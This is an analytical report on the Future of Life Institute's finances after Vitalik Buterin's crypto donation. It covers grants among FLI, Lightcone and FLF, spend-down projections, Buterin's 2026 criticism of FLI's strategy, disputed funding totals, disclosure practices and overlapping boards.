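The Improve the News Foundation received $8.0 million in two grants, according to Kindora. Max Tegmark, the president of both FLI and Lightcone, founded it to help readers get a more balanced understanding of controversial news. FLI had already given it general support in 2021 and $2.95 million in 2022. In total, it has received at least $10.95 million, more than any other identified recipient that does its own work, apart from FLI and FLF. For comparison, FLI recorded a combined $2.25 million for IASEAI and the Federation of American Scientists in 2024.

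Buterin may well have no objection to this use, which fits the "pro-epistemics" part of the roadmap he saw before the donation. But Tegmark was a director of both FLI, which made the grants, and Lightcone, which received them. Lightcone's other three directors were his wife and two longtime colleagues on FLI's board.

Lightcone gave $1.89 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation and $40,000 to the Civil Liberties Foundation. FLI also pays some of the Beneficial AI Foundation's costs in advance, and at the end of 2025 the Beneficial AI Foundation owed FLI $163,034.

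FLI paid Tegmark a salary of $466,421 in 2022. It paid him nothing in 2023 or 2024, when related organizations paid him $409,755 and $457,840 respectively. The summary data does not include the payer's name.

### How long the money could last

If Lightcone kept paying FLI $45.2 million a year, as in 2025, and earned nothing on its investments, the $174.4 million it had at the end of 2024 would run out in about November 2028.

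Each year's closing balance is the opening balance plus the investment return, minus $45.2 million. The table uses a 5 percent return and assumes that Lightcone pays at the end of each year. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| End of year | No return | 5 percent return |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 174.4 | 174.4 |
| 2025 | 129.2 | 137.9 |
| 2026 | 84.0 | 99.6 |
| 2027 | 38.8 | 59.4 |
| 2028 | 0 | 17.2 |
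| 2029 | 0 | 0 |

At the 2025 rate, Lightcone is spending down the gift. A 5 percent return would make the money last only about half a year longer, because the balance left to invest shrinks so quickly. Even with a 10 percent return, it would run out soon after the end of 2029. To keep the $174.4 million intact at a 5 percent return, Lightcone could pay out only $8.7 million a year, half of what FLI spent in 2024.

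This estimate ignores Lightcone's other grants, which averaged about $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024. If those continued, the money would last a little over three years without investment returns, or three and a half years with them. The starting balance may also be out of date. Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Sparks, NV* lists an unlabeled figure of $78.7 million next to Lightcone's name. If that is a more recent balance, less than two years of payments remain, but it could equally be a year's receipts.

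Money held elsewhere could extend the period considerably. The estimate leaves out new donations, FLF's own funds and whatever remains in the accounts at Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest amount left out is the $180.9 million that FLI gave to unidentified recipients in 2022. If a related organization still holds all of it and is willing to fund FLI, the money would cover another four years of spending at the 2025 rate.

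## The dispute over the size, purpose and transparency of the funds

Buterin criticised FLI in a post on X on 13 March 2026. In the opening lines, which EtherWorld reproduces, he wrote that people often mentioned his gift and connected him to FLI's "various policy actions", and that he wanted to correct the record. He shares FLI's concern about existential risks but objects to how it now campaigns. Other critics, several of them allies of President Trump or of the AI industry, think rich donors have manufactured public fear of AI.

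### Buterin's objection

According to Buterin, FLI went through "an internal pivot" after his donation and made cultural and political action its main method, which he considers a departure from the broad roadmap he saw in 2021. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before he went public. Malwa reports that FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's request for comment, so its side comes mostly from Buterin's summary. He says FLI believes that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is arriving quickly, and that someone has to counter the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies.

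FLI's accounts partly support Buterin. Its spending on advertising and outreach roughly tripled in 2025, and half of the grants it highlighted that year went to projects aimed at the public or a particular community. But grants of all kinds still made up 58 percent of its 2025 spending, and it continues to fund research on nuclear war. Malwa's conclusion that FLI is "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" in ways that trouble Buterin overstates the amount. Apart from the 2022 transfers, FLI spent about $102 million in total from 2021 to 2025.

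FLI's point about lobbying budgets also has some merit. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* collects press reports on Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The fund raised $125 million in 2025, more than FLI spent in five years. But FLI is not the fund's only opponent. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports more regulation.

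Buterin's main example is biosafety, where he says FLI mostly wants AI models and the machines that synthesize biological material to refuse dangerous requests. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes him calling this approach "very fragile", because people can jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its rules) or fine-tune it (train it further until it drops them). He fears that campaigners who rely entirely on such safeguards will next want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world. He thinks this would make the rest of the world an enemy.

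The first step of that argument is stronger than the second. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so its built-in refusals offer little protection against a determined user. A company that sells synthetic DNA is in a better position because it controls a physical product and can check each order. Campaigners who see a guard fail could also add other defenses. Buterin's prediction holds only if campaigners have put all their "eggs into this strategy", as he puts it, and FLI's wider grantmaking suggests that FLI has not.

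He also argues that governments nearly always exempt their own national security agencies from limits on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a source of the danger. His example is pandemic lab leaks from government programs. Such an exemption would leave a gap in any FLI-backed rule, though the rule could still restrain everyone else.

Buterin prefers an approach he calls d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, which means building protective technology quickly and giving it away. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) lists air filtration, early pandemic detection and secure computer hardware among his priorities, and says he recently allocated about $40 million to them. FLI spent a similar amount in all of 2025.

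Buterin did not break with FLI completely. He praised the FLI-backed "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which calls for keeping humans in charge, for bringing together conservatives, progressives and libertarians from America, Europe and China. He also welcomed FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power, and ended by wishing the organization well and urging it to be careful. These comments all concern FLI, and the three news reports do not mention FLF or Lightcone.

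### What a donor can expect after an unconditional gift

Buterin has no contractual grounds for complaint. The Future of Life Institute says in its 2025 accounts that its managers and board may spend unrestricted money on anything that serves its main objectives, which include "initiatives for safeguarding life". That phrase is broad enough to cover an advertising campaign about AI. If a US charity spends money outside its stated purposes, the state attorney general can usually intervene, but a donor who attached no conditions generally cannot.

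Buterin could have restricted the gift to certain kinds of work, or paid it in installments and stopped when he disagreed. Neither would have been easy in May 2021, because he thought the price was about to collapse and delay could reduce the gift's value. He also expected FLI to get only $10–25 million for the coins, and few donors would negotiate detailed terms in a hurry for a gift they thought was worth a small fraction of its market price.

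Buterin's remaining influence over the donated funds is informal. CryptoRelief, which received the other half of the coins he gave away, used part of the proceeds for medical infrastructure in India and part to support Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative. FLI has instead moved away from his priorities. If it changed its strategy because he objected, critics could reasonably ask whether it was keeping its promise that he has no role in its decisions. FLI could still explain the shift to him and the public without giving him a vote.

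### Claims of a billion-dollar campaign

Reporters were looking into FLI's donors well before Buterin's post. In November 2023, *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) described warnings about AI as part of a coordinated, well-funded effort to influence lawmakers and the public. Brownell looked for shared donors and ideas, and found that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given money to both FLI and the Center for AI Safety, the groups behind that year's two best-known open letters. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time.

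Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, replied that FLI had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. FLI's accounts support his point about the money. Its revenue from all sources between 2014 and 2020 was about $13.5 million, so Open Philanthropy's share was tiny compared with Buterin's gift. In Brownell's article, Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, makes a better argument about influence. He thinks abundant funding affects which topics junior academics choose, which could happen without any coordination.

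The gift drew attention in March 2024, when Brendan Bordelon wrote about it for Politico under the headline "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a critical profile, cites his article for the size of the gift and for critics' objection that FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would protect large technology companies by making it harder for start-ups to compete. Buterin raised a similar worry two years later.

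The best-known totals come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches how people talk about technology. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", she used funders' websites and public donation databases to estimate that effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into work on AI existential risk since 2014. In a later X post, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that this tally and a larger one of $883 million both left out FLI's $665 million, and that including it would raise them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

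Adding the gift counts money twice only if the earlier tallies already included grants that FLI paid out of it. But the sum mixes the grants in her databases, which funders paid to people working on AI risk, with the $665 million paper value of coins that one organization received and mostly saved. FLI probably got about $542 million for them. If she had added only the $102 million that FLI spent through 2025, both totals would have stayed below $1 billion, though part of the $180.9 million with no identified recipient may also have reached AI risk groups. FLI's remit also includes nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

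Adding up the income each organization reports leads to serious double counting, because the same money appears again each time it moves between them.

| Income reported | $ million |
|---|---|
| FLI, from Buterin, 2021 | 665.8 |
| Lightcone, from FLI, 2022–2023 | 169.1 |
| FLF, from FLI, 2022 | 25.0 |
| FLI, from Lightcone, 2023–2025 | 70.5 |
| **Apparent total** | **930.4** |

The apparent total is 40 percent too high. Much of the $70.5 million in the last row appears three times, because it went from Buterin to FLI, then to Lightcone, then back to FLI.

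In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to blame a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence that "propaganda money" had changed the debate, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his charge and two replies. Open Philanthropy said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both the risks and the benefits of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize.

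Adelstein's reply is more damaging. If the money had created the distrust, people's fears should resemble the donors' fears. The poll cannot show the effect of the money either, since China and the United States differ in many other ways. FLI must have contributed little to any such effect by the time Sacks made his charge, because it spent $7.7 million on advertising and outreach in 2024 and 2025, or about two cents per American, and its multimillion-dollar national campaign began three months after he made it.

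According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt also told readers that Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor. That is hard to reconcile with her post on X, in which the gift to FLI was larger than the entire half-billion-dollar tally. The claim can be true if her later data include much more money from Open Philanthropy, or if she counts only the money that has been spent and leaves out what FLI saved.

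The largest figure comes from a 2026 report on effective altruist donors and Anthropic by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The group's *The $43 Billion Machine* summarizes the findings as $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion promised. The promises, 86 percent of the total, depend largely on Anthropic's seven co-founders selling their shares and keeping pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and nobody knows how much of that would go to AI policy. Of the money already spent, $3.9 billion came from grants by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That figure probably covers all its causes, including global health.

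The group's descriptions of the money also conflict. The summary puts political giving at $611 million, with 99.8 percent going to Democrats. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti applies the same percentage to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a much narrower set of donors. He also describes the full $6 billion as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". The New York Post then reported that the $611 million went to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organizations such as FLI. Buterin's gift cannot be part of that sum, because its recorded value exceeds $611 million.

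The summary calls FLI a front group for donors including Moskovitz, Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried, and Buzzetti says that Anthropic backs the groups in the report. FLI's finances do not fit these claims. FLI says on its current finances page that it refuses money from Anthropic and every other AI company. In 2025, donors other than Lightcone gave it $36,821 in total, so a hidden patron could have given very little that year. FLI's closest connection to Anthropic is Jaan Tallinn, a director of FLI and Lightcone, who was an early investor in the company.

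Pixel Envy instead criticizes the report's political ties. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The Post article also quoted the director of Build American AI without mentioning that Leading the Future runs the group. These ties explain why the report concentrates on one side's money, but the problems with its totals would matter regardless of who published them.

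### FLI's income on its website and in its accounts

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) own description of its funding is also hard to follow. On an earlier version of its finances page, FLI put its 2024 income "from individual and new donors" at $85,000 and said that its endowment had covered the rest of its spending. ProPublica lists FLI's revenue for the same year as $21.3 million. The exact amounts in FLI's 2024 audit and the grant recorded in Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* explain the difference.

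| FLI's revenue in 2024 | $ |
|---|---|
| Grant from Lightcone | 21,050,000 |
| All other contributions | 86,620 |
| Other revenue | 135,893 |
| **Total** | **21,272,513** |

The $85,000 figure is therefore accurate, within rounding, for the donors it covers. FLI used the term "our endowment" for a grant from a separate legal entity, which the page did not name. FLI itself began 2024 with net assets of only $1.2 million. The grant more than covered the shortfall, and FLI's net assets grew by $3.9 million over the year.

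The same thing happened a year earlier. InfluenceWatch, citing the EU's lobbying register, gives FLI's stated income for 2023 as $624,714, including $600,000 from one person. FLI's accounts for that year show contributions of $4,874,714. The difference is $4,250,000, the amount Lightcone gave FLI that year. FLI said that Buterin's donation had paid for the remainder, so it disclosed the original source of the money but not that Lightcone now controlled it.

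FLI's page refers to an "endowment", but FLI had no investments left at the end of 2025, so the fund does not appear in its accounts. FLI can fairly argue that the word is accurate in economic terms, since the money started as Buterin's gift and the same few people oversee it.

FLI's current page is better in some ways. It now takes its spending figures from audited accounts and links to the latest Form 990. But it no longer gives an income figure, and it still does not mention Lightcone. The clearest public statement of who funds FLI is a line naming Lightcone in the 2025 audit, which is in the German parliament's lobby register.

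Together, these documents do not show how much of the gift is left. FLI and Lightcone had a combined $179.5 million at the end of 2024, a third of what FLI had three years earlier. That total excludes FLF, the donor-advised funds and the unidentified recipients of 2022. Consolidated accounts for all the related organizations would cancel out the payments between them and show one balance, but not which charities received money through donor-advised funds.

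### Who oversees the money

FLI, FLF and Lightcone shared four directors in 2022, including Meia Chita-Tegmark and her husband. She also kept Lightcone's books, according to the return on Siviq. At the end of 2025, Aguirre sat on the boards of seven non-profits besides FLI, including FLF, Lightcone and FLI's sister organizations in Europe and Asia.

Relatives often serve together on the boards of small charities, and US law allows it, but here the same people approved very large payments as givers and accepted them as recipients. Lightcone reported identifying no conflicts of interest in 2022, the year of the largest payment. That is defensible because conflict-of-interest rules mainly concern private gain, and Lucido's *Lightcone Foundation* lists all four of the foundation's officers as unpaid.

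The grants to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded, are harder to assess because outsiders cannot check whether he stayed out of the decisions. FLI publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and Lightcone provides its own on request, but US charities do not have to publish their board minutes.

Family ties also came up in an earlier controversy, over a grant proposal from the foundation of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper that critics describe as far-right. In January 2023, Tegmark went on the Effective Altruism Forum to post FLI's statement about rejecting the proposal, and readers asked about his brother's connection to the paper. He answered that his brother had published some articles there but had never worked for it or been paid. Because FLI did not make the grant, this is weak evidence of favoritism.

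FLI has also changed how it describes Tallinn's role. On the older page, it named him as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. It now says that he has donated in the past, votes as one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others, and that "no other donor past or present" has any influence. Taken literally, this last claim cannot be right, because Aguirre helps to run both FLI and its largest current donor, Lightcone.

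FLI presents the gift as a guarantee of its independence. Lightcone supplied 99 percent of FLI's revenue in 2025, so no company, government or outside philanthropist can change FLI's course by threatening to stop giving, which protects its independence but also leaves them unable to restrain it. Buterin cannot take his money back. Only Lightcone's directors, all of whom were also directors of FLI in 2022, could cut off most of its funding.
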